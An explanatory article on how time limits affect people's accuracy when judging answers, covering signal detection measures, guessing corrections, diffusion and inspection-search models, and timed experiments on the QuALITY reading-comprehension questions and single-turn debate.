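# Speed and accuracy when people judge answers under time limits

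## What a time-limited judging experiment measures

A time-limited judging experiment asks people to decide, within a set time, whether an answer is right or which of several answers is best. Typically, a judge has 45 seconds with a science-fiction story of about 5,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes) and must pick the right answer to a question about it from four options. Reading the whole story would take about 15 minutes, so the judge skims, searches for a name or a phrase, and chooses. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired people to do this for *QuALITY* to find out which of their reading-comprehension questions a hasty reader could answer. Most later experiments on judging long texts under time limits use the same questions.

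These experiments study the speed-accuracy tradeoff, the loss of accuracy that comes with deciding faster. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces its measurement in choices back to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied in an orderly way with the time they took. The tradeoff now matters for AI too, because developers pay people to compare answers and use the verdicts to train models and rank rival ones. If hurried judges overlook an error, developers may reward a model for making it.

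Slower judgments cost more. Pang and colleagues paid about $0.33 per judgment under the 45-second limit, bonuses included, and about $0.73 without a limit. The second figure is low for careful work because the judge read a story once and then answered twenty questions on it in 50 to 60 minutes. Experts are even harder to find in large numbers. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), the researchers had experts check a first set of solutions, then switched to Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro because expert checking did not scale. They still used the experts' labels to test the model.

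### Judges, labels and two kinds of mistake

A judge is a person who decides whether an answer is right or which answer is better, such as the reader with 45 seconds or someone marking a chatbot's reply as acceptable. To score the judge, an experimenter needs a gold label, the answer that counts as correct. For each QuALITY question, three or five people read the whole text with no time limit and then answered. The gold label was the majority vote among their answers and the question writer's. The readers outvoted the writer on about 4% of the questions.

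Accuracy therefore means agreement with a label, and labels can be too narrow. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) covers AI models that grade answers against source passages, some of which contain a planted false claim. The label recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted claim. When people reviewed 25 apparent false alarms, they found that none were real false alarms, and that in 22 of them the AI grader had caught a different real error.

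The chance level is the accuracy of blind guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. A judge who approves a summary with the wrong date commits a false acceptance. A judge who rejects a correct calculation because the method looks odd commits a false rejection. Many papers use "false positive" instead, which can mean either error. In *OSReward* (2026), where AI models decide whether a computer-using agent has finished its task, a false positive is an approval of unfinished work, and such approvals made up 88% of the errors on one benchmark. In *SARSteer* (2025), where an AI model screens answers for safety, a false positive is a safe answer flagged as unsafe. There were 43 of these among 500 answers, compared with 3 unsafe answers that the model missed.

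Sensitivity is how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, and response bias is a general lean towards approving or rejecting. For example, a judge who sees ten right answers and ten wrong ones, and approves nine of the right ones and one of the wrong ones, has high sensitivity and no bias. A judge who approves nine of each has zero sensitivity and a strong bias towards approval.

### The same accuracy with opposite errors

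Percent correct does not separate sensitivity from bias. Suppose two judges each judge the same 100 answers, 50 correct and 50 wrong.

| | Correct answers approved | Correct answers rejected (false rejections) | Wrong answers approved (false acceptances) | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 45 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 70% |
| Judge B | 25 | 25 | 5 | 45 | 70% |

Judges A and B both score 70%. Judge A's detection rate (the share of wrong answers caught) is 50%. Judge B catches 90% of the wrong answers but also rejects half of the correct ones. Training a model on Judge A's verdicts would give very different results from training it on Judge B's.

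Signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions on uncertain evidence, puts numbers on the difference. It supposes that every answer gives the judge some impression of rightness, that correct answers give a stronger impression on average, and that the judge approves whatever passes a certain line. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions from correct and from wrong answers. Bias is a matter of where the judge draws the line. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas

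d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

where H is the share of correct answers that the judge approves, F is the share of wrong answers that the judge approves, and z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. A negative c means a lean towards approval. Judge A has H = 0.9 and F = 0.5, hence d′ = 1.28 and c = −0.64. Judge B also has d′ = 1.28, with c = +0.64. They are equally good at telling right from wrong and lean equally far in opposite directions.

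A third judge who approves 37 of the correct answers and 13 of the wrong ones has practically the same d′, doesn't lean toward approving or rejecting, and scores 74%. So accuracy can change by four points with no change in ability. It can change much more when the mix of answers changes. If 90 of the 100 answers were correct and the judges approved correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before, judge A would score 86% and judge B 54%, while someone who approved everything without looking would score 90%.

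The distinction affects how to reduce errors. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This usually happens because their bias changes, so remedies for failing sensitivity would not help. Stanislaw and Todorov also note that d′ is free of bias only if the impressions from right and wrong answers both follow bell curves of the same width. Approve-or-reject data alone cannot show whether they do.

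A judge who must choose among several options compares them and doesn't need a threshold for accepting an answer. Percent correct is then a fair measure of sensitivity, provided the judge has no prior bias towards, say, the first option (Pang and colleagues shuffled the order). But a multiple-choice experiment like QuALITY cannot show whether hurried judges tend to approve answers. That requires an experiment in which judges see one answer at a time and may reject it.

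### Correcting for guessing

Scores from tasks with different numbers of options need a common scale, and the usual one is the correction for guessing:

k = (p − g)/(1 − g)

Here p is accuracy, g is the chance level and k is the share of questions to which the judge knew the answer. The formula assumes that the judge guesses blindly on the other questions and gets a share g of them right. Accuracy is then p = k + (1 − k)g, and solving for k gives the correction.

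A score of 60% on two-option questions gives k = (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.20, which means that out of 100 questions the judge knew 20 answers and guessed the other 80, getting 40 of those right. A score of 50% on four-option questions gives k = (0.50 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.33, or about 33 answers known and another 17 guessed correctly. The 60% score is therefore the worse performance. Signal detection theory ranks the two scores the same way, with a d′ of about 0.36 for the first and about 0.8 for the second.

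School examiners have used an equivalent rule for a century. They subtract W/(n − 1) from the number of right answers, where W is the number of wrong answers and n is the number of options. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, date this version to 1924 and report a common objection to such corrections, that people are usually somewhere between knowing an answer and guessing blindly. For example, a judge who never knows the answer but can always rule out two of the four options, and guesses between the other two, will score 50% on average, which gives k = 0.33.

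There is also evidence against the know-or-guess model. It predicts that as a person becomes readier to say yes, correct and mistaken yeses will rise together along a straight line, but according to a National Academies text on detection, the measured line is curved. The correction is still useful as a scale, and k is best read as a score on that scale rather than a literal count of things known.

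The choice of g can matter more than the theory. Pang and colleagues gave language models the questions and options without the texts, and the best model scored 43.3%, far above the 25% expected from blind guessing. The options evidently contained clues. Raising g from 0.25 to 0.433 lowers k from 0.47 to 0.29 for a judge who scores 60%. The models had trained on thousands of similar questions, so 0.433 is probably too high a value of g for a person, but 0.25 may well be too low.

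Luck also has a large effect on scores in small samples. According to a table in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, about one in ten people guessing blindly would get 8 or more of 20 four-option questions right, and a score of 8 corresponds to k = 0.20. Experimenters therefore mix in catch questions, which are easy items that show whether a judge is trying. One in ten QuALITY questions was a catch question, such as one asking who said a quotation, which a single text search would answer. Pang and colleagues dropped anyone who scored below 50% on these questions in a round.

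Experiments differ in how they score questions that judges run out of time to answer. QuALITY counts a blank as wrong. *Low-priority items are held in visual working memory*, a memory experiment with two options, leaves timed-out trials out of the analysis. If a judge runs out of time on 10 of 100 two-option questions and gets 54 of the other 90 right, the first rule gives an accuracy of 54% and a k of 0.08, while the second gives 60% and 0.20. Tighter time limits produce more blanks, so the choice of rule affects the result more.

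### How experimenters restrict time

"Forty-five seconds" can mean quite different things, depending on what the judge may do before, during and after them.

Under a deadline, the judge may answer at any moment up to the limit. In the usual laboratory version, as Heitz describes it, one deadline applies to a whole block of trials, and a tone or message marks a late reply. Because judges know the limit beforehand, they can adapt by settling for less evidence or by giving up at once on anything that looks hard. In *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014) set out the theory that people who want to earn the most from correct answers should demand less and less evidence as the deadline approaches. Heitz advises experimenters to time people on the same task without a deadline before choosing one. People just guess if the deadline is far too short,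 and a long enough deadline has no effect.

In a response-signal experiment, judges cannot plan when to answer. They look at the material until a cue comes at an unpredictable moment, then must answer at once with whatever evidence they have gathered. In Reed's 1973 experiment, the cue was the disappearance of the display. Judges may not answer before the cue, so they cannot rush through with quick guesses. But when the cue comes late, they may have decided long before it, in which case the recorded time overstates how long the decision took. In a comparison that Heitz reviews, Dambacher and Hübner gave the same people the same task with deadlines and with response signals. The two methods agreed surprisingly well, though people did somewhat worse with signals.

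Limiting viewing time removes the material, but the judge can keep working from memory for as long as the experimenter allows. QuALITY also sets a deadline for answering. The text disappears after 40 seconds, and the judge has 5 more to choose. The judge first reads the question and all four options with no time limit, and the countdown starts only when the judge presses a button to reveal the text. Judges reported spending 11 to 12 minutes on ten questions, or about 70 seconds each, so at least 20 seconds per question fell outside the 45-second limit. The limit therefore covers searching the text and choosing an answer, but little of the work of understanding the question. The same limit would be much stricter if the clock started when the question appeared.

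Requiring a fast pace for a whole batch does not limit the time spent on any single answer. The judge can rush the easy items and save time for the hard ones, or stop caring about the hard ones. Laboratories often create time pressure by shortening the pause between one reply and the next item. Suppose a careful judgment takes 10 seconds and is right 95% of the time, while a hasty one takes 5 seconds and is right 80% of the time. With a 2-second pause, hasty judging produces about 6.9 correct answers a minute and careful judging about 4.8. With a one-minute pause, careful judging produces slightly more. Experiments confirm that people speed up when the pause is short, although Heitz notes that even those who adjust may need 20 trials to settle into a new pace, and that some people never change theirs.

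## How accuracy depends on time: three models

A judge with 60 seconds usually does better than one with 30, but how much better depends on how the judge uses the time. Someone comparing two answers on a general impression gains a little from each second of reading, while someone looking for one wrong date in a long answer gains nothing until they find it. Researchers have a formula for each of these cases, and a simple curve that fits many kinds of judgment and assumes nothing about how the judge decides. They can fit any of the three to a few measured scores and predict accuracy at time limits they haven't tested.

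### The response-signal curve

The curve is

d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ))) for t > δ, and d′(t) = 0 before that

where d′(t) is the sensitivity of a judge who must answer after t seconds. The start time δ is the moment when the judge begins to do better than guessing. The asymptote λ is the sensitivity that the judge approaches with ample time, and the rate β sets how fast the judge gets there. At 1/β seconds past the start time the judge has reached 63% of the asymptote, and at 3/β seconds 95%.

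Suppose a judge has a start time of 5 seconds, 1/β = 20 seconds and λ = 2. If the judge has no bias towards approving or rejecting, accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. This judge's accuracy is 50% at 5 seconds, 65% at 15, 74% at 25 and 81% at 45, and it never gets past 84%.

Wayne Wickelgren, a psychologist who promoted this approach in the 1970s, objected to experiments that record only how fast people answer when they are trying to be accurate. Near the asymptote the curve is almost flat, so a difference in accuracy too small to notice can go with a large difference in time. The judge in the example gains only three points between 45 and 105 seconds. Wickelgren wanted experimenters to measure the whole curve. Ratcliff's *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (1978) sorts the six methods on Wickelgren's list into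 three classes. Experimenters can change how careful people are, through instructions or payoffs. They can control the time of the answer, with deadlines, response signals or a narrow time band. Or they can let people answer freely and compare the fast replies with the slow ones. Ratcliff set this last method aside because it mostly reflects how long right and wrong answers take and shows little about what extra time would do.

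Response signals, the unpredictable cues to answer at once, give the cleanest curve of accuracy against time. In an experiment Reed published in 1976, people memorised one, two or four letters, then saw a test letter and had to decide whether it was one of them. The signal came anywhere from 7 milliseconds to 4.1 seconds after the test letter, and Reed kept only replies made between 100 and 500 milliseconds after the signal. Reed calculated d′ for each delay and found that it rose steeply at first, then levelled off. Ratcliff put the asymptote for a single letter at 3.2, which is about 95% correct for someone with no bias toward either answer. Brian McElree later applied the method to sentences, to compare how quickly people notice different kinds of violation.

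Accuracy at a single time limit is not enough to estimate the three parameters separately. Suppose judges see claims about a subject they half know, where more time adds little to their first impression (λ = 1.5, 1/β = 10 seconds). They also see sums that they could check by hand, slowly but with near certainty (λ = 3, 1/β = 35 seconds). The start time is 5 seconds for both.

| Time limit | Accuracy on half-known claims | Accuracy on checkable sums |
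|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 62% | 58% |
| 25 seconds | 74% | 74% |
| 5 minutes | 77% | 93% |

The sums look harder than the other task at 10 seconds, and they are much easier at five minutes. An experimenter who used only the 25-second limit would conclude that the two tasks are equally hard.

The curve can be used for almost any judgment that an experimenter can interrupt, but it describes the rise in accuracy without explaining it. It can also mislead about single judgments. If a judge jumps from pure guessing to knowing the answer, at a moment that differs from item to item, the average over many items still rises smoothly, just as it would if the judge improved steadily on every item.

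### Adding up noisy evidence

The diffusion model assumes that people collect unreliable evidence bit by bit, and that errors happen because the total sometimes favors the wrong answer. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) traces the model's use in decision making to a statistical test that Barnard and Wald developed independently during the Second World War. The test chooses between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible.

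Suppose that a judge is comparing two answers and that each second of reading yields one piece of evidence. On average a piece favours the better answer by an amount v, but the pieces vary with a standard deviation s, because the judge also notices things that point the wrong way. After t seconds the total has a mean of vt. Its standard deviation is only s√t, because random variations partly cancel. When time runs out, the judge picks whichever answer is ahead. The judge is right if the total is above zero, and the chance of that is

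accuracy = Φ(vt/(s√t)) = Φ(v√t/s)

With v/s = 0.1, accuracy is 58% at 4 seconds, 69% at 25 seconds, 84% at 100 seconds and 98% at 400 seconds. Because accuracy depends on the square root of time, going from 69% to 84% takes four times as much total time, and going on to 98% takes four times as much again. Accuracy starts at chance and rises fastest near zero time, so very short limits give up the accuracy that takes the least time to gain. Bogacz and colleagues note that picking the side that is ahead is the best possible rule for a fixed amount of time, so a judge with this quality of evidence cannot beat these figures.

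In this version accuracy approaches 100% for anyone patient enough, which is unrealistic. Ratcliff's remedy was to let the quality of the evidence differ between items. If the average evidence varies from item to item along a bell curve with mean v and standard deviation η, then

accuracy = Φ(v/√(η² + s²/t))

The noise term s²/t shrinks as the judge reads longer, but η² does not, so accuracy levels off at Φ(v/η). The table again uses v/s = 0.1 and compares identical items with items that vary a great deal (η = v).

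| Time limit | Accuracy, identical items | Accuracy, varying items |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 58% | 58% |
| 25 seconds | 69% | 67% |
| 100 seconds | 84% | 76% |
| 400 seconds | 98% | 81% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 84% |

The variation hardly affects accuracy at 4 seconds but lowers it by 17 percentage points at 400 seconds. The missing 16% are items on which the evidence favours the wrong answer on average, such as a fluent, well-organised answer with a mistaken premise. More time makes the judge wrong more often on those items. Taking a majority vote of more judges doesn't help either if they all see the same misleading evidence.

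Reed's data are a strong test of this version of the model. The formula for sensitivity is d′(t) = λ/√(1 + s²/(η²t)), and the ratio s²/η² alone determines the curve's shape. Ratcliff had already fixed that ratio for earlier experiments, in which people answered whenever they were ready. With the same ratio, and 220 milliseconds allowed for seeing the letter and pressing the key, the curve fitted Reed's data very well. Ratcliff's values imply that people reached 71% of their final sensitivity after about 0.2 seconds of comparing and 91% after one second.

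#### Stopping when the evidence seems sufficient

A judge under a generous limit need not use all of it. The diffusion model covers this case by supposing that the judge stops as soon as the total reaches a threshold b in favour of either answer. Bogacz and colleagues give the results for identical items:

accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−2vb/s²)) and mean time = (b/v) · tanh(vb/s²)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. With v/s = 0.1 again, a judge who sets the threshold for 84% accuracy needs 57 seconds on average, against 100 seconds for a judge who must spend the same time on every item. For 98% the figures are about 180 and 400 seconds. Judges who choose when to stop save time on the items where the evidence happens to pile up quickly and spend it on the others. An experimenter who gives every item the same fixed time takes that advantage away.

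The stopping rule also accounts for an older finding. Pew (1969), in *The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic*, looked at many kinds of task and found that the log odds of a correct response rise in a straight line with reaction time. In the diffusion model, the log odds are 2vb/s². At high accuracy the tanh term is close to 1, so the log odds are about 2(v/s)² times the mean time, which matches Pew's straight line. Pew's line has no ceiling, so it can only describe part of the range.

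The model represents a person who is told to hurry by lowering the threshold. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, report experiments in which people watched a cloud of dots and decided which way some of them were moving. Making the direction harder to see changed only the quality of the evidence, v, while telling people to be fast or accurate changed only the threshold. Payoffs have a similar effect. Banks and Atkinson (1974) found that people made about 1% errors when the payoffs stressed accuracy and between 10% and 30% when they stressed speed. To see whether the model could produce an effect of similar size, Ratcliff started from parameter values typical of a different experiment and moved the thresholds closer together, which raised the average error rate from 2% to 18%.

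With v/s = 0.1, accuracy could level off at 84% because items vary as much as those in the table, because the judge stops after 57 seconds on average and ignores the rest of the time, or because the judge forgets. Bogacz and colleagues describe a model of forgetting in which evidence leaks away, and a judge who loses about 2% of the total each second would also level off at 84%. Notes would help a judge who forgets, and a reason to continue would help one who stops early, but neither would help with misleading items. It may not be possible to identify the cause from the curve alone. Smith and Ratcliff (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Time-Controlled Processing Tasks*, show that variation between items and decaying evidence make similar predictions for experiments with imposed response times.

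#### A head start towards approval

The model also applies to a judge who sees one answer at a time and must approve or reject it. The judge may begin with a head start h towards approval, perhaps because most of the earlier answers were fine. The judge approves if h plus the evidence is above zero. The bias measure c is then −h/(s√t), so the bias towards approval shrinks as time passes. With v/s = 0.1 and h equal to s, the judge approves 62% of wrong answers after 4 seconds and 18% after 100 seconds. Without the head start, the figures would be 42% and 16%.

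Bias can also arise if a judge reads each piece of evidence a little too charitably, adding k to the evidence every second. Then c = −k√t/s, so the lean towards approval grows the longer the judge reads. Time pressure could therefore make a judge more or less approving, depending on the source of the bias. Ratcliff and McKoon distinguish the two sources by the spread of reaction times, because a head start shifts both the quickest and the slowest replies, while a charitable reading shifts mainly the slowest.

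All of this rests on data from very quick decisions. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the diffusion model to single-step choices that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average. A judge with 100 seconds reads, looks something up, changes approach and reads again. The figures for v/s = 0.1 therefore only illustrate how the model behaves. The model is best supported for quick comparisons, such as which of two short replies sounds more helpful.

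### Searching for a fault

Checking a summary for an invented date is a different kind of work. The judge either finds the fault or doesn't, and until then has no evidence against the answer. Engineers who study factory inspection treat this as a search problem. Assume that each glance falls at random somewhere on the material and has a small probability p of catching the fault. After n glances the chance that the judge has still missed it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a glance takes g seconds, there are t/g glances in t seconds, and the chance of a miss is very close to e^(−t/τ), where τ = g/p is the mean search time. Hence

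detection rate = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

For example, if each glance takes 0.3 seconds and has a 1.5% chance of finding the fault, the mean search time is 20 seconds. For a fault with a 1 in 400 chance of being found per glance, it is 120 seconds.

| Time limit | Detection rate, τ = 20 seconds | Detection rate, τ = 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 78% | 22% |
| 60 seconds | 95% | 39% |
| 180 seconds | nearly 100% | 78% |

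The engineer Colin Drury used models of this kind to study inspectors at work. What the detection rate means for accuracy depends on what judges do when they find nothing. If a share w of the answers is wrong and judges approve whenever they come up empty, then

accuracy = 1 − w·e^(−t/τ)

In this model, every error is a false acceptance. At zero time the judge approves everything and scores 1 − w, where w is the fraction of answers that are wrong, so accuracy starts at 50% only when half the answers are wrong. With a 30-second limit and τ = 120 seconds, accuracy is 61% if half the answers are wrong and 92% if a tenth are, although the judge misses 78% of the wrong answers in both cases.

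This formula contains the correction for guessing. With w = 0.5, accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5k, where k is the detection rate, as in the know-or-guess model for two options, except that here the "guesses" are all approvals. This makes d′ a poor summary of this kind of judging, because the judge approves every correct answer and the d′ formula gives an infinite value when that approval rate is 100%.

Judges are assumed to approve an answer when they find no error in it, but this isn't always sensible. It maximises accuracy only if most of the answers in which the judge has found no error are right. Suppose 70% of the answers are wrong and τ is 120 seconds. After 30 seconds without finding an error, the chance that the answer is wrong is still 65%, so rejecting it is more likely to be correct. This holds until the judge has searched for about 102 seconds. A judge who knows that most of the answers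 are wrong can therefore produce false rejections and no false acceptances from the same search.

#### Hidden faults, repeated faults and orderly readers

Faults in real answers vary in difficulty, which slows the later gains because the easy faults tend to be found first. If half the faults have a mean search time of 20 seconds and half of 120, detection is 50% at 30 seconds, 67% at 60 and 89% at 180. Assuming that all faults were alike and extrapolating from the score at 30 seconds would predict 75% at 60 seconds and 98% at 180. Having several faults in one answer makes detection easier, because finding any of them is enough to reject the answer. Three independent faults with mean search times of 120 seconds each are together as easy to catch as one with a mean of 40 seconds, so detection at 30 seconds rises from 22% with one of these faults to 53% with all three.

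Random search is also wasteful, since many glances land where the judge has already looked. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* replaces it with an orderly search. In the simplest case, the judge never looks at the same place twice, so a judge who would need 20 seconds on average with random search covers everything in 20 seconds. The chance of detection then rises in a straight line, reaching 50% at 10 seconds (39% for random search) and 100% at 20 seconds (63%). *Extension of the visual search models of inspection* also derives the detection rate for orderly searches whose glances overlap. People reading a long answer from top to bottom probably fall somewhere between random and orderly search. Under a tight limit, they catch everything near the start and nothing in the part they never reach.

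Inspection researchers separate searching from deciding. A judge may look straight at a false sentence and still accept it. If the judge recognises only a share r of the faults found, the detection rate becomes r(1 − e^(−t/τ)). This has the same shape as the response-signal curve with a start time of zero and a ceiling of r. Extra time doesn't help a judge who doesn't know that a formula is wrong.

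The search model also gives an answer to a practical question, how long a judge should get. The Buffalo inspection work balanced the cost of time against the cost of errors, and a simple version is easy to derive. If every answer gets the same t seconds, a second costs C, and approving a wrong answer costs L, the total cost per answer is Ct + wL·e^(−t/τ). The cheapest time is

t = τ · ln(wL/(Cτ))

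or zero if that comes out negative. Suppose a judge earns $18 an hour, which is half a cent a second, and a fifth of the answers are wrong. If each false acceptance costs $2.50, the best limit is 32 seconds for faults with τ = 20 seconds. For faults with τ = 120 seconds it is zero, since the first second of searching costs 0.5 cents and prevents about 0.4 cents of damage. If a false acceptance costs $10, the best limits are 60 seconds and about 145 seconds. Well-hidden faults therefore call for either much more time or none at all.

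A time limit moves the judge along a given curve, while other changes replace the curve. This distinction resolves a puzzle that Drury took up in *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry*. In tasks where effort is the bottleneck, faster inspection means more misses, yet factories that improve quality often speed up production too. Hurrying inspectors lowers t, whereas better lighting, for instance, could lower τ. A fall in τ from 120 to 20 seconds would raise detection at 30 seconds from 22% to 78%.

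The inspection model fits best when the material is much larger than a person can see at a glance and the fault is obvious once seen, such as a crack in an aircraft panel or a wrong name in a long text. It does worse on small displays. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, people looked for a C among Os or an O among Cs and had to answer at controlled times. Accuracy grew at about the same pace however many letters were on the screen, which would be unexpected if people checked them one by one. A model in which people take in all the letters at once, with some noise, fitted the data very well, but a one-by-one model did not.

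### When judges change their method

Each of these formulas assumes that people with less time do less of the same thing, which is sometimes true. Potthoff, Ramotowska and colleagues (2023), in *Time-pressure Does Not Alter the Bias Towards the Canonical Interpretation of Quantifiers*, had 43 people judge sentences such as "most of the As are B", with made-up words for A and B, against a stated percentage. In half the blocks, people were told to be fast and promised a picture of a puppy as a reward, and they did answer faster. In the diffusion model that best fitted their replies, the speed instructions only lowered the threshold, and the point at which people began to count a share as "most" stayed at 50%. These were quick decisions, though, and the analysis left out replies that took longer than 5 seconds.

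Potthoff and colleagues also cite cases where time pressure changed the judgment itself. Bott and Noveck found in 2004 that people under time pressure more often took "some" to mean "some and possibly all", whereas people with more time tended to read it as "some but not all". If all of the trials found a benefit, a judge checking the claim "some of the trials found a benefit" could mark it true when hurried but false with more time. Similarly, hurried people choosing between lotteries fall back on a default. Increasing t along a single curve does not describe either change.

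Accuracy can also depart from the curve when people switch between guessing and careful work. Ollman and Yellott proposed in the 1960s that hurried people sometimes do this. Suppose a full judgment takes 20 seconds and is right 90% of the time, while a guess takes one second and is right half the time. A judge who must average 10 seconds per answer can fully judge 47% of the answers and guess the rest, for an accuracy of 69%. Accuracy is 79% at an average of 15 seconds and 90% at 20 seconds. It rises in a straight line because each answer gets either a full judgment or a guess. Recording the time for every answer reveals the mixture, because the guesses cluster at one second.

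With long texts, judges have good reason to switch methods depending on the time limit. The two curves from the first table could describe one judge who can either search the text for a keyword, which is quick but has a low accuracy ceiling, or read it properly, which is slow but has a high one. Keyword search is the better choice below about 25 seconds, and reading is better above that. A judge who knows the limit in advance can choose accordingly, so the measured scores would follow the keyword curve up to that point and the reading curve afterwards. Fitting a single curve to limits of 10 and 20 seconds would put the ceiling at 77%, although the same judge reaches 93% in five minutes. A response signal hides the limit, so the judge must choose a method without knowing which will be more accurate.

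Predictions from accuracy at a single time limit are unreliable, even if the judge never changes method. Suppose half the answers are wrong and a judge scores 69% at 25 seconds. The diffusion model predicts 84% at 100 seconds if all items have the same drift rate, and 78% if the drift rate varies across items with a standard deviation equal to its mean (η = v). The inspection model predicts 93%. Measuring accuracy at two or three more limits would narrow the range of predictions. Counting wrongly rejected and wrongly approved answers separately helps distinguish the models even at one limit. At 69% accuracy, an unbiased judge who adds up noisy evidence would reject 31% of the correct answers and approve 31% of the wrong ones, while a judge who searches for faults would reject none of the correct answers and approve 62% of the wrong ones.

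## Answering questions about a long text in 45 seconds to five minutes

Fitting any of these curves requires scores at several time limits on the same kind of question. For long texts, the closest thing to such a set comes from the QuALITY questions, which researchers have given to people under limits of 45 seconds, 90 seconds, three minutes and five minutes, and with no limit. Scores on the four-option questions are almost identical at 45 seconds and five minutes, and far higher when judges read the whole story. This may not mean that extra time is useless until a judge can read everything, because the studies used different judges, and often different pay and numbers of options.

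### Questions written to defeat a hurried reader

Pang and colleagues wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming or by searching for a phrase. They hired 22 writers through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers worked on each text, and each read it in full and wrote ten four-option questions about it. Most of the texts are stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and the rest are magazine articles and other nonfiction. The texts run from about 1,500 to 6,000 words and average roughly 4,000.

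Careful readers voted to set each question's gold label, and five other judges answered it under the 45-second limit. Writers earned $12.50 per text, plus a $1.20 bonus for each question if most careful readers agreed with the writer's answer, most found the question clear, and most of the timed judges got it wrong. On average, writers earned the bonus on 4.2 of their ten questions. After each round they learned which wrong options had most tempted the careful readers, so they could make the next batch harder.

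The researchers kept 6,737 of the 7,620 questions, dropping those that had no majority answer or that most careful readers thought unclear. They called a question hard if most of the five hurried judges got it wrong, which was true of 3,360 questions, almost exactly half of those kept.

A hurried judge's main problem is probably finding the right place in the text. Careful readers rated about a quarter of the hard questions, and slightly fewer of the easy ones, as needing a third of the text or more. They rated a little over half as needing a long paragraph or two, which a judge could read in about a minute if someone pointed to it. These shares are rough because the readers disagreed a good deal. Searching for words from the options doesn't reveal the answer. Always picking the option that shares the most words with the text is right 26.6% of the time, which is practically chance.

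### Forty-five seconds

Judges with 45 seconds chose the right answer 48.2% of the time, and individual judges with no limit did so 91.2% of the time. Blind guessing would score 25%. Corrected for guessing, these accuracies are k = 0.31 and k = 0.88. The judges with 45 seconds also got 83.8% of the catch questions right, so they were evidently trying and had enough time to find a quotation or rule out three silly options.

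The untimed figure is somewhat too high because each judge's vote helped decide the gold label that the judge was then scored against, and because the researchers dismissed 11 judges for low accuracy. In a cleaner check, three new judges answered each of 367 questions, and their majority vote matched the gold label 93.5% of the time. Individual accuracy of about 85% would produce that result if the judges' mistakes were independent, but it would have to be higher if they tended to miss the same questions. Even 85% gives k = 0.80, so the gap between hurried and careful judging remains very large.

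With practice, judges' accuracy under the same time limit rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, which takes k from 0.19 to 0.45. Pang and colleagues think the judges worked out better ways to search. But the researchers also raised the pay slightly after the first round, and most of the dismissals came after the first two rounds, which left a stronger group. Meanwhile, the writers were paid and coached to write questions that hurried judges would miss, which should have lowered scores. The 19-point rise is larger than any difference between time limits in the studies that follow, except when judges can read the whole text.

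Which questions Pang and colleagues counted as hard also depended partly on luck. Suppose that all the questions were equally difficult and every judge had a 48.2% chance of getting each one right. Luck alone would then put 53% of the questions in the hard group, and the judges whose answers put them there would average 31% on them. New judges with the same 45 seconds would score 48.2% on those same questions. The questions do differ in difficulty, since the new untimed judges' majority vote was right on 97.0% of the easy ones and 89.1% of the hard ones. But some questions are in the hard half because the five original judges happened to do badly on them, so a later experiment that gives the hard questions to other people for longer will find some improvement that the extra time didn't cause.

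### Ninety seconds, with excerpts and arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested whether judges who can't read the whole text do better after seeing a case for each answer. They took questions from a draft of QuALITY, doubled the time limit, and cut the four options to the right answer and one wrong one. They used only questions with a tempting wrong option, meaning one that at least three of the five hurried judges had chosen or that most of the careful readers had named as the best decoy.

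Fourteen experienced writers read the texts and argued for whichever answer they were given. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and cited one to three excerpts of up to 250 characters from the text. When a judge chose the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong. The set has 2,944 arguments about 112 texts, and half of the arguments are for wrong answers.

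The 194 judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked before starting the 90-second clock. When the time ran out, the material disappeared and they had 30 more seconds to answer. To discourage guessing, they were paid 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer. They learned immediately whether they were right. Each judge worked in all three conditions at different times, and nobody saw the same question twice. Judges had only the text in one condition, the text and excerpts for both options in another, and the text, excerpts and arguments in the third. Clicking on an excerpt took the judge to that place in the text.

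The table shows accuracy by who originally found the wrong option tempting. The top row covers about half of the questions.

| Who had found the wrong option tempting | Text only | Text and excerpts | Text, excerpts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful judges | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried judges only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful judges only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

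Excerpts helped in every row, but adding arguments reversed part of the gain. Judges with excerpts were also faster, taking a median of 54 seconds against 69 with the text alone. The search model from factory inspection would predict this, because excerpts, like better lighting, shorten the search without changing the time allowed. But excerpts are far from a full solution, since k in the top row rises only from 0.36 to 0.47. Half of the excerpts came from writers who were trying to persuade judges of the wrong answer.

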